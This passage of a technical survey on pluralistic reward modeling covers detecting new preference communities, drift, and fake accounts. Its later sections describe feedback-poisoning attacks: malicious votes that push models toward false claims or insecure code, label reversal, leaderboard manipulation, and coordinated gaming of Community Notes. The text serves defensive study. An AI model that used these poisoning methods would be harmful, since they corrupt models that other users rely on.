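Developers can get more evidence without changing the prior by choosing more informative comparisons. If sources differ on only one of every ten pairs, the average information per comparison falls from 0.37 to 0.037 nats, and each member of a five-person community needs to make about 170 comparisons. Showing only the pairs on which the sources differ reduces this to 17, but nobody knows in advance which pairs will distinguish an unseen group.

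Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, deal with this by testing whatever the existing data cover least. Their first algorithm, Off-C²PL, uses stored comparisons to estimate each person's preference weights, with a margin of error that depends on the direction in which the data are weakest. Unlike COLDB, it starts with no links between people. It links two people only if the distance between their estimates, plus their margins, is below a threshold. It then pools each person's data with those of the people directly linked to them.

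In the second algorithm, A²-Off-C²PL, the person responds to additional questions. For each one, the algorithm selects the pair of answers that differ most along the directions where the pooled data are least informative, then updates the estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the reward that one test user loses because the system doesn't know their exact preferences. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit for stored data is:

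√d × (1 + threshold × √(comparisons from mismatched neighbors)) / √(information in the weakest direction)

A higher threshold brings in more data but also more neighbors with different preferences. There are no such neighbors if the threshold is no larger than the smallest real gap between groups. When the data are weak in only one direction, each additional question can replace up to d ordinary comparisons, where d is the number of features. If that direction starts with 25 units of information, 75 well-chosen questions raise the total to 100 and halve the limit.

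The guarantee doesn't show how soon the algorithm would recognize a community, and the published margins are very cautious. With 40 users, two features, 95% confidence and a threshold low enough to rule out mismatches, two people with equal amounts of data would each need more than 5,000 comparisons before the algorithm could link them. Members of a small new community would therefore stay unlinked for a long time, and each would have to rely on their own answers.

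The experiments used 768 features and at most 1,000 stored comparisons per person, so the guarantee against mismatched neighbors did not apply. One used 40 simulated users in eight groups, and another used about 40 real annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. On the Reddit data, Off-C²PL lost 61.5% less reward than k-means clustering and 86.2% less than learning each annotator's preferences separately. On the simulated data, its advantage over separate learning was only 3.4%, but clearly larger when each user had few comparisons.

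In the active test, each method that used stored data began with 20% of it, then asked 500 questions. Choosing the questions actively instead of at random reduced the loss by 57.5% on Reddit and 18.0% on the simulated data. These results support active questioning, but few chatbot users would answer 500 questions. The researchers also had to estimate the annotators' true preferences by fitting a model to the full dataset, and they did not hold back a group to see whether the algorithm would find it.

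### What false discoveries cost

Looking harder for small communities also turns up more groups that aren't real. Suppose 1,000 people each make 19 comparisons and choose at random. The five who pick the better-sourced answer most often will do so about 81% of the time, which could easily look like a shared taste.

With α = 1, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of these 1,000 people would look more like a member of a new group than of the old one. The expected number of such people is 0.7 with α = 10 and 4.4 with α = 100. These figures assume a uniform prior on a new group's rate and that everyone else is in one group. Raising α from 1 to 100 therefore increases false alarms more than fiftyfold, but it reduces the evidence needed to detect a real community of five only from 6.3 to 5.3 nats per member.

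Raising α means assuming that small communities are more common. If a company sets α ten times too high and the model gives a 90% chance that a community is real, the true chance is 47%. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing people into finer subgroups adds sampling error, and that a model can exaggerate differences that respondents' answers don't support.

A prior on the number of groups, which Miller and Harrison recommend for avoiding spurious groups, makes very small groups harder to detect. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) notes that it tends to give groupings with tiny clusters less probability than a Dirichlet process mixture does. In the previous section's example, one group has a 10% chance and two groups have a 9% chance. If every way of dividing the population into shares is equally likely, a lone user needs 13.2 nats instead of 6.9, and five people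 need 7.2 each instead of 6.3. Fifty people still need about 4.0 each. The prior therefore screens out single-person groups but barely affects a community of fifty. It also makes sampling harder. *Stochastic Block Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2025) warns that a large group that forms too early is especially difficult to break up under such a prior, and uses split-merge moves to do it.

### Which communities PRISM could reveal

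Several of the personalization methods were tested on the PRISM dataset. To build it, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, 1,396 of whom talked with chatbots and rated the answers over 27,172 turns, or about 19 turns each. People born in the United States or the United Kingdom made up 42% of the participants.

The table shows how consistent a community would have to be to be found, if its members shared a taste and everyone else split evenly. Each turn counts as one comparison. The categories only illustrate sizes, since people born in the same country or with the same religion may not share preferences about chatbots. The counts include a few people who completed only the survey.

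| Participants | Number | Nats needed per member | How often members must pick their favorite kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in South Africa | 91 | 3.7 | 80% |
| Born in Israel | 47 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Muslim | 31 | 4.8 | 84% |
| Born in Nigeria | 19 | 5.3 | 85% |
| Buddhist | 12 | 5.8 | 86% |
| Born in India | 9 | 6.1 | 87% |

These rates are hard to reach because they apply to every comparison. Participants chose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues asked them to divide their conversations equally among controversial subjects, personal values and anything they liked. If a community's taste mattered only in the controversial third, each member would provide six or seven useful comparisons, worth at most 4.5 nats. The model could not then identify a community of 31 even if its members always agreed. Some turns are also more informative than others. In the first turn of each conversation,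 participants compared up to four answers from different chatbots. Later turns gave them two answers from the same chatbot, which were usually similar.

Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest that real differences in PRISM may be much weaker than the table requires. Chatbot rankings did vary by region, with one chatbot falling seven places among participants from Asia and another rising seven among those from Africa. But only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

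A developer could still learn that a community exists before being able to list its members. Suppose 31 of the 1,396 participants pick the better-sourced answer 75% of the time, a preference too weak to identify them individually. Without this community, about 13 participants would pick that answer in at least 15 of 19 comparisons by chance. With it, about 28 would, and roughly half of them would be members. A live service could then ask those 28 people 20 more questions each, which would raise the odds that a typical member belongs to the community from about even to 14 to 1. This would take 560 answers instead of the roughly 28,000 needed to ask everyone, but it would miss the half of the community whose first answers didn't stand out.

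## Telling a new group from an old one that has changed

Accounts that clearly share an unfamiliar taste may still belong to people the system has already modeled, whose preferences have changed. The basic CRP can't distinguish them from a new group because it doesn't use the order in which answers arrive, a property called exchangeability.

### Why ignoring order causes trouble

Suppose a group picks the short answer in 900 of its first 1,000 comparisons and in 120 of the next 200. Its rate has fallen from 90% to 60%, but the average over all 1,200 comparisons is 85%. The model assigns the same probability to these answers in any order, so it can't distinguish a group that changed its mind from one that always picked short answers 85% of the time. The chatbot then keeps responding to a preference that nobody holds.

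Drift can also make the model open a second group for the same people. This is most likely when the model sorts sessions or single choices, as Watanabe and colleagues' travel model does, instead of assigning each person's whole history to one group. Suppose the 1,200 answers came from 60 sessions of 20 comparisons each, and α is 1. In the first session after the change, a member picks the short answer 12 times. Those answers are about 134 times as probable under a new group with a uniform prior as under the old group's 90% rate. The old group has 50 sessions, so the chance that the model opens a new group is 134 / (134 + 50), or 73%.

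If that session and the next nine join the old group anyway, the group's average falls only to 85%, and another such session still has a 15% chance of starting a new group. If the average had fallen to 64%, that chance would be below 0.5%. A model that sorts all 60 sessions at once would give odds of more than 50 million to one in favor of putting the last ten in their own group.

### Forgetting old answers

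A forgetting factor reduces the weight of older answers. With a factor of 0.99, the latest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.99, the one before that 0.99², and so on. An answer loses half its weight after 69 newer ones. In the example, the last 200 answers carry 87% of the total weight, so the estimated rate is:

0.87 × 60% + 0.13 × 90% ≈ 64%

A factor of 0.999 would give 82%, hardly better than the plain average. But faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier. With a factor of 0.99 and a true rate of 60%, the standard error never falls below about 3.5 percentage points, however many answers the group gives, because old answers hardly count.

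Forgetting can also erase a group that is only temporarily inactive. Suppose a group of teachers has 500 sessions, and the system reduces every group's size by 10% a day. After a ten-week summer break, the teachers' group has a size of about 0.3. With α = 1, the prior then favors a new group over the teachers' old one by about three to one. If the system reduced sizes by 1% a day instead, the group's size would still be about 247 after the break.

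Keeping the old reward function, as MOLe keeps its old networks, reduces the damage. If a returning teacher picks the short answer in 18 of 20 comparisons, a stored 90% rate of picking short answers makes those choices six times as likely as a new group does. The teacher would rejoin the old group with a probability of about 65%, despite the group's tiny size. Developers could also apply the forgetting factor only when a group's members give new answers, but then an abandoned group would never disappear.

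### Groups that persist, move and die

The recurrent CRP, which Amr Ahmed and Eric Xing introduced in 2008, builds forgetting into the prior. As Ahmed and Xing explain in *Scalable Dynamic Nonparametric Bayesian Models of Content and Users*, it divides time into periods, such as days, and ignores order only within each period. A group's weight is the number of members it has gained so far in the current period, plus a discounted count of past members:

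e^(−1/λ) × (size one period ago) + e^(−2/λ) × (size two periods ago) + …, up to Δ periods ago

A new group still has weight α. If Δ is 0, each period has an independent CRP. If Δ covers the whole history and λ is infinite, the model is a single CRP in which time has no effect. With weekly periods, λ = 4 and Δ = 12, a group with 100 sessions every week has a past weight of about 335. This falls to 112 after four weeks without sessions and to zero after twelve, when the model drops the group.

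The recurrent CRP also lets a group's parameters change from one period to the next, so it can represent drift. Suppose the typical random change in a group's reward gap is set at about 0.2 a week. If the share preferring one response falls from 90% to 60%, the gap falls from 2.2 to 0.4. In a single week, that is nine times the typical change, which makes a new group more plausible. Over a year, the random weekly changes typically add up to about 1.4, so the same fall would not be surprising. Because the model relies heavily on the speed of the change, it can mistake an old group that changes its mind overnight for a new one, or treat a new community that arrives gradually as drift in an old one.

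Xiang and Shiraito (2025), in *A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment*, use a different rule, which keeps track of individual members. In each period, a member stays in the same group with probability p, the "stickiness" parameter. Otherwise the member chooses again through a CRP that uses the previous period's group sizes and counts anyone already placed in the current period. Suppose p is 0.9, α is 1, and groups A and B have 700 and 300 members. For the first member of A that the model considers:

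P(stays in A) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 700 / 1,001 ≈ 97%

P(moves to B) = 0.1 × 300 / 1,001 ≈ 3%

P(opens a new group) = 0.1 × 1 / 1,001 ≈ 0.01%

The model estimates p from the data. Each group keeps the same parameters in every period, so the model represents a person's change of mind as a move to another group. If everyone in A adopted the same new taste, the model would put them all in a new group and leave A empty. A developer could see that all the new group's members came from A and treat the change as drift.

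| | Basic CRP | Recurrent CRP | Sticky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps a group going | All past members, however old | Recent members, with older ones discounted | Members who stay, plus the previous period's group sizes |
| How preferences change | They don't | The group's parameters move | Members move between groups |
| How a group appears | Weight α against everyone so far | Weight α against recent members | A member leaves their old group and opens a new one |
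| How a group dies | Only if re-sorting empties it | No members for Δ periods | Its last member leaves |

Xiang and Shiraito tested their model on civil rights activity in the US House of Representatives from 1933 to 1973, including votes, petitions, speeches and bill sponsorships. They grouped state parties, such as the Democrats of one state, to find out when the two national parties switched positions. The traditional account is that party leaders caused a sudden break in the 1960s. With a change-point model, a common tool for such questions, they would have had to assume that every state party switched at the same moment.

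The change was more gradual in the sticky model's estimates. The probability that a Northern and a Southern Democratic party belonged to the same group fell rapidly in the 1930s and was almost zero by the early 1940s. Northern Democrats and Northern Republicans then separated during the 1940s. Southern Democrats were most united in the early 1950s and began to divide quickly after 1955. Xiang and Shiraito conclude that the realignment was gradual, with faster periods around the 1948 election and during the civil rights movement.

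However, a state party is not a fixed set of people. Its position can change because its representatives changed their minds or because voters replaced them, and the model treats both as a move by the same party. A reward model that tracked countries or companies instead of individuals would have the same problem.

Other models relax exchangeability differently. *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes* allows dependence across time or space and reports that this can fit sequential data better. In *The Dynamic Chinese Restaurant Process via Birth and Death Processes*, groups grow and vanish as members enter and leave. None of these tests used a reward model. Developers would still have to decide how much change to expect from real users.

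### How much real preferences move

The largest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose one, call a tie or vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%.

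People's relative preferences were much steadier. Among votes that picked one of the two answers, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen during the first months of the data. So a reward model trained only on which answer people prefer would have missed most of this drift. A system trained on "good" and "bad" ratings, such as PREC, could be more exposed to it.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the voters had changed or new ones had replaced them. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter, and by 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair of models again. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. A system that grouped people by such ratings could mistake the later arrivals for a new community with high standards, even though long-standing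 voters had also become harsher.

The site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" in these results could be several people who share a connection. A stable average could also hide opposite changes in two groups, and it shows little about specific tastes, such as a preference for short answers.

Everyday preferences can change more sharply after events in people's lives. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about matters such as food, planning and work style. Participants named a planned experience and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, and the survey did not ask people to compare chatbot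 answers.

That inconsistency can be large. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it "much better," and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better." With only ten participants, these rates are rough, but few people's values are likely to change that much in three days.

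*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone gave different scores to identical content. It classifies 57% as "non-attitudes," where the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, people could reasonably judge the content in several ways that could conflict. Only one case counted as instability in a genuine preference. The sample is too small to establish how common real changes are, but it gives reason not to treat every reversed answer as drift.

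### Methods that follow one person

Several methods published in 2026 try to keep up with a changing user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, give each user an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a shared language model. They score each new piece of the user's writing as follows, where both log-probabilities are averages per token, or word fragment:

drift score = (base model's log-probability − adapted model's log-probability) + base model's log-probability

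The difference in parentheses is large when the adapter has not yet learned the user's new pattern. The last term lowers the score of garbled text, which is improbable even under the base model. For example, text with a log-probability of −2.0 under the base model and −2.4 under the adapted model scores −1.6. If the adapted model already predicts the text well, with a log-probability of −1.5, and the base log-probability is unchanged, the score is −2.5. Garbled text with log-probabilities of −6.0 and −6.5 scores −5.5.

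In each period, SPRInG updates the adapter on the 30% of texts with the highest scores. It also stores up to 50 texts that the adapter still predicts badly, so it can retrieve them later. Kim and Kim tested it on abstracts by real researchers and product reviews by real customers. Between the first and last of five periods, each author's writing changed 1.9 to 7.1 times as much as it varied at random, depending on the measure and task. But Kim and Kim caution that not every change in writing reflects a change in preference. A researcher who starts a new project may write about different things without wanting different answers.

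Selective updating helped, but much of the improvement came from updating on less data. On abstracts, the adapter's ROUGE-1 score was 0.324 when updated on the 30% of texts with the highest drift scores, 0.312 on a random 30% and 0.300 on all of them. On reviews, the scores were 0.313, 0.312 and 0.309. SPRInG always selects 30% of the texts, even if the user hasn't changed, so its drift score ranks texts by possible drift but does not test whether drift has occurred.

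A developer could check which members of a group gave the answers with the highest scores. If these answers come from most members, the group has probably changed. If they come from a few accounts, updating the group's reward function on them could pull it toward a new community and away from the rest of the group.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system that stores each user's preferences as written notes. PAHF asks the user a question when the notes don't make clear what to do, then revises them if the user corrects its action. If preferences switch K times over a long series of tasks, an agent that updates after the first mistake following each switch makes at most K mistakes due to the switches. Without corrections, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The proof assumes that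 a correction reveals the right action.

The PAHF paper tested agents on simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. On household robot tasks, PAHF's final success rate was 68.8%. An agent that could only ask questions before acting scored 35.7%, below the 44.8% of an agent with no memory, because it relied on outdated notes and stopped asking. In a shopping test, however, the question-asking agent scored 56.0% and the agent without memory scored 27.0%.

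Reward models could fail in the same way if developers collect comparisons only where the model is uncertain. Once a group seemed well understood, developers would stop asking its members questions that could reveal a change. A service should keep asking established groups a few questions. It should also wait for several members to give similar corrections before concluding that the group has changed, since one person's correction may not represent the group.

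*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a method that trains a model on the user's next message. SDPO calculates how probable each token of the model's answer was before and after the model sees that message. If the user replies "make this more formal," informal words become less probable, and training makes the model less likely to use them next time.

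In one test, a simulated user reversed their preferences after 250 interactions, for instance from short, casual answers to detailed, professional ones. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. Another test introduced three compatible preferences, one every 500 interactions, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

The successful reversal points to a risk for a model shared by many people. If the first 250 interactions came from one group and the rest from a new group with opposite tastes, the training data would look the same. SDPO would adapt to the new group and overwrite what the first group still wanted. Whether it should do so depends on who sent the messages, so the system has to keep track of users' identities.

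### How the three approaches handle drift

A model that opens new groups can respond quickly to a sudden change, but it may keep an outdated group alongside the new one. Time-aware rules can let the outdated group fade, but they also need a way to recognize returning members. CODuel assumes the population doesn't change.

If the system places users on a continuum, it can adjust a person's weights when their taste changes without deciding whether a group has changed or a new one has formed. But forgetting older answers leaves less data for each estimate. Halving the useful data in the earlier example with 20 comparisons would raise the standard errors from about 0.7 to 1.0 for brevity and from 1.1 to 1.5 for sources. Changes in the population average are easier to track because everyone's answers contribute to it.

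With a fixed set of groups, someone whose preferences change can move to a group that already has the new preference, such as one that wants long answers. If a whole group develops a preference that no existing group has, retraining its reward function can account for the change, provided the group still has the same members. If newcomers caused the apparent change, retraining would serve the old members worse, so a scheduled review should check the membership first.

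### Data that can separate the two diagnoses

The most useful evidence is repeated choices by the same people, because a group's overall rate can be the same whether its members changed or new people arrived. Suppose the group's rate of choosing short answers has fallen from 90% to 60%. All its members may have changed, or they may still choose short answers 90% of the time while half of the recent choices come from newcomers who choose them 30% of the time.

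A developer could ask 20 long-standing members to repeat one earlier comparison each. About 12 should pick the short answer if the group changed, and about 18 if newcomers caused the drop. Treating 16 or more as evidence of newcomers would be wrong only about 5% of the time under either explanation. Twenty people are enough because the test compares just two possibilities and the change is large. The test assumes that these people are typical, which may not be true if dissatisfied members have left.

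The table shows what a developer would expect to find under four explanations.

| Explanation | Long-standing members | Newcomers | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old group changed | Most change in the same way | Resemble the changed members | Mostly stay the same |
| A new group arrived | Stay the same | Differ from the old members | Mostly stay the same |
| The old group split | Some change and others don't | May resemble either part | Mostly stay the same |
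| Everyone's standards moved | Change | Resemble the changed members | Change in the same direction |

To allow for ordinary inconsistency, the developer could repeat some comparisons after a few days and others after a few months. If people reverse 20% of their choices after three days and 35% after three months, the extra 15 percentage points are better evidence of drift than the full 35%. The three-day figure could be too low if people remember their first answers.

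Fixed reference questions help identify a change that affects everyone. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift on Chatbot Arena from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A reward-model developer could show every group the same set of answers each month and look for groups whose choices change differently from the rest.

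Users can also report a change directly. Li and colleagues gave language models simulated conversations in which a life event had changed someone's preference, then asked them to choose the answer that person would now want. Even when given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.

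When people change their judgment of an answer, it is sometimes necessary to ask them why. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser tool that asks people to reconsider a chatbot's answer after they have had time to act on it. In a two-week trial with eight participants, their later judgments sometimes differed from their immediate ones. Someone who liked confident financial advice and then lost money may still want good advice from a chatbot, but now know that the first answer didn't provide it.

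## Telling a real group from a fake one

Repeating old comparisons can show whether a group has changed, but not whether its members are real, because whoever controls fake accounts can make them answer the same way every time. A developer needs other evidence, and most ways of getting it also make things harder for real communities.

### Why consistent fakes open a group sooner

A method that can add groups creates a new one when some accounts agree closely with one another and differ from everyone else. Fake accounts can fit that description better than most real communities do.

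In the earlier example of fifty people inside a group of 1,000 that otherwise splits evenly, members who pick the better-sourced answer 90% of the time need 11 comparisons each to supply the required 4.0 nats. Fifty fake accounts that pick it every time need six each, because they supply ln(2), or 0.69 nats, per comparison. Real members also care about their shared taste to different degrees and spend many of their comparisons on unrelated matters, so they need even more comparisons.

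Fake accounts have less to gain under the other two approaches. With a fixed list, they can't create a group, but they can pull an existing group's reward function toward their answers or campaign for a new group at the next review. With a continuum, they affect other people only through the shared features and the population average.

### Votes that change a model for everyone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what an ordinary chatbot user could do with only prompts and up or down votes. They trained small open models on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which had malicious votes. On multiple-choice questions, a model went from choosing a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time to choosing it as much as 65% of the time. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of the model's solutions contained a security flaw that the votes had favored. Scores on a general-knowledge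 test barely changed, so a routine quality check could have missed the attack.

The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. In a test with fake financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% with none. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happens because the malicious votes all push in one direction, while the ordinary votes mostly concern other things and don't cancel them out.

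A large honest population also gives a Dirichlet process mixture limited protection. If the group in the earlier example grows from 1,000 to 100,000, each of the fifty fake accounts needs about 8.6 nats instead of 4.0, or 13 comparisons instead of six.

The attack had limited effect on open-ended questions about the invented animal and the financial news, where the models mostly relied on what they had learned before. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, only 16% of the answers contained the false content. The study shows that a small number of coordinated votes can affect other users. It doesn't show how easily such votes could lead a reward model to open a new group, because its models learned directly from votes, with no reward model or groups.

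*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) uses a simple reward model that predicts ratings from a weighted sum of text features. It develops guarantees about how much harm an attacker can do by adding bad data during training, and warns that poisoned feedback could make a reward model favor particular demographic groups or political entities. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2024 attack with a cruder goal, RankPoison, in which a malicious annotator reversed some preference labels and made a model write noticeably longer answers.

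### Taking over a small group

Fake accounts could also join a real group and change it from within. The closest data come from Chatbot Arena, where a Bradley–Terry model turns people's votes into scores for whole chatbots rather than for individual answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated dishonest voting alongside 1.7 million real votes and found that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change a leading chatbot's rank. When the paper appeared, the site's operators knew of no real attempt to do this.

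Chatbots with fewer votes were easier to move in the rankings. A chatbot in fifth place with 47,703 votes needed 3,127 dishonest votes to rise four places, while one near the bottom with 2,443 votes needed only 381.

Small preference groups have the same weakness. Suppose the members of a group pick the short answer 90% of the time, and 25 fake accounts join that always pick the long one. The rate falls to 88% in a group of 1,000, but to 60% in a group of 50. The model would probably reject accounts that differed this much on everything, but it might keep ones that shared the group's other preferences. Small groups therefore have the most to gain from protection against fakes, though they also suffer most of the harm it causes.

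### Manufactured agreement on Community Notes

Community Notes is the system that X, the social network, uses to decide which user-written fact-checks to display. Contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the core algorithm models their ratings like this:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A viewpoint is a single number that usually reflects political leaning. The last term accounts for support from only one side, so a note reaches the required quality score of 0.40 only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Like the continuum methods, the algorithm infers each rater's position from their choices, but it produces one quality score for everyone and doesn't create groups.

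Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at Stanford and X tested this core algorithm on historical production data in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). They simulated fake accounts whose rating histories suggested a range of viewpoints, then had the accounts coordinate their ratings of one note. The table shows how many notes the accounts could push over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The narrow range covers viewpoints that the researchers managed to imitate in a simulation, and the wide range covers those of real raters.

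| Note's quality score before the attack | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% is for the lower half of notes and the wide range. The attack did not work on the worst notes. The test also left out X's other safeguards and assumed that nobody else responded. In practice, a note shown publicly attracts more ratings and may lose its status.

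Imitating a preference group with fake accounts probably takes less knowledge of the system than manipulating Community Notes does. The accounts imitating a group only have to look alike, whereas on Community Notes they have to look different from one another before they agree.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people, some of whom coordinated to mark down helpful notes of one leaning. Once these raters made up about 20% of the total, none of the targeted helpful notes got through, while the other notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to viewpoint, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. An attacker would struggle to control 20% of the raters on a large service, but in a group with fifty real members,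 13 fake accounts would make up about 20%.

X's code includes a filter that removes people whose ratings too often contradict the final decisions. In a test with bad raters who did not coordinate, the filter worked well while they were rare but failed once they reached about 12%. By then their votes had changed the decisions that the filter used to judge everyone. If a reward model judged accounts by their agreement with their group, enough fake accounts could make the honest members look like outliers.

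### Penalizing accounts that are too alike

The clearest test of whether tight agreement can fool a system comes from federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each trains the model on its own records and sends back an update. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) simulated ten hospitals learning to predict which patients would die in the hospital, then added fake participants.

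The table shows the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.50. Half of the participants are fake except where noted.

| Defense | Identical fakes | Varied fakes | Fakes trained on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the median of the updates | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum: use the update closest to its neighbors | Below 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
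| FoolsGold: penalize similar updates | 0.89 | 0.46 (one-third fake) | 0.89 |
| Identity check | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Krum chose a fake update because the fakes were identical and so formed the tightest cluster. A method that creates new groups would tend to create one for such a cluster for the same reason. The comparison is loose, since these were updates to a medical model rather than preferences. Also, both Krum and the median still worked when only a third of the participants were fake.

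FoolsGold does the opposite and reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too similar. It gave identical fakes no weight. But when the fakes varied enough, the honest hospitals resembled one another more than the fakes did, and FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. In the test where a third of the participants were fake, the fakes had all the weight within 16 rounds.

Similarity is an even worse warning sign for preference groups, because similar preferences are what define them. Suppose fifty real members judge the same 20 pairs, and each picks the group's favorite kind of answer 90% of the time. About six of them will pick it all 20 times and so have identical records. Penalizing identical records would hurt these six, who express the group's taste most clearly, and would miss fakes that were as inconsistent as real people.

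X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and may recalculate a note's score without their ratings. This makes it harder to reuse a set of fake accounts. However, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that activists and other grassroots groups can coordinate openly and honestly. It reports that researchers have had good results detecting coordination, but only limited success separating authentic coordination from inauthentic.

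### Looking for accounts that contradict their group

An earlier method looks for people who don't fit. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, assume that a few members of each real group occasionally give false feedback. Their detector, OCCUD, relies on an algorithm that finds groups by cutting links between users, as COLDB does. It then works as follows:

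1. Estimate each group's preferences, giving less weight to feedback on options about which the system is still uncertain.
2. Estimate each user's own preferences, with equal weight for all their feedback.
3. Flag the user if the two estimates differ by more than a margin of error.

In this test, AUC is the probability that OCCUD ranks a random dishonest user as more suspicious than a random honest one. It reached about 0.85 on synthetic and MovieLens data and 0.84 on Amazon reviews, but only 0.63 on Yelp reviews, the only real dataset with true labels for dishonest users. Detection was also slow. On the synthetic data, the AUC was 0.60 after an average of 200 interactions per user and reached 0.85 only after 1,000. The users gave numerical feedback rather than comparisons. Wang (2025) presents OCCUD and COLDB in separate chapters of the thesis *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive,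 and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*, and calls the online detection of malicious users "an important but open research area."

OCCUD could miss a group whose members are all fake, because the group's estimated preferences come from those members, so none of them contradicts the estimate. It could also flag people from a real unseen group as dishonest if they are still linked to an older group, because their preferences differ from that group's estimate.

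Huang and colleagues propose a test for Chatbot Arena that has a similar problem. It calculates how improbable an account's votes would be for an ordinary voter and flags accounts below a 1% threshold. This assumes that honest people have similar preferences. Suppose most people pick the better-sourced answer 20% of the time. The test would flag anyone who picked it in at least six of ten comparisons, including 99.8% of a real community whose members pick it 90% of the time. The same improbable answers would make a Dirichlet process mixture more likely to open a new group.

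The test also missed simulated attackers who followed the public ranking on votes that didn't involve their target. Huang and colleagues could catch these attackers by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for accounts that copied them, but doing so made the public ranking less accurate.

### Checking who is behind the accounts

Because choices alone may not separate fakes from real people, some systems check identity. In the hospital study, a licensing authority gave each real hospital a digital credential, and the system accepted updates only from hospitals that had one. It rejected all 15,785 fake submissions during training. Accuracy stayed normal even when 60% of participants were fake.

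The identity check did not stop real hospitals that misbehaved. When the two largest hospitals trained on reversed labels, the average AUC fell to 0.41. Adding the median restored it to 0.89, because the two dishonest hospitals were a minority of the ten. The defenses worked better together because the median fails when fakes are the majority, and the identity check prevented that.

Chatbot users don't have licenses as hospitals do, so a company would have to rely on weaker evidence such as phone numbers. X requires Community Notes contributors to verify a phone number. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this costs an attacker about $3 a month per account, or roughly $30 for the ten accounts that could move a vulnerable note. Requiring older accounts or stricter phone checks would raise the price, but it would also exclude legitimate contributors, because a community that has just arrived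 will have mostly new accounts and some of its members may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Identity checks also can't stop an attacker who pays real people to vote.

A company could limit how many comparisons each account contributes. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the behavior of ordinary users, for instance by setting it at the median. With a limit of ten, the fifty consistent fakes in the example at the start of this section would still open a group, because they need only six comparisons each. The fifty real members need eleven each, so they would not. The limit stops a few accounts from dominating by contributing many comparisons, but it favors groups whose members always answer consistently.

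### Asking a random sample

Fake accounts can gather wherever their votes will have the most effect. A company can counter this by choosing at random whom to ask. X uses a version of this defense for Community Notes. Everyone can still rate any note, but X recalculates each note's quality using only the ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the overall score. Using a cost model, Selvam and colleagues calculate that if each note drew on a random 1% of eligible accounts, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost of the attack from about $30 to $3,000. This calculation does not measure how well X's filter works.

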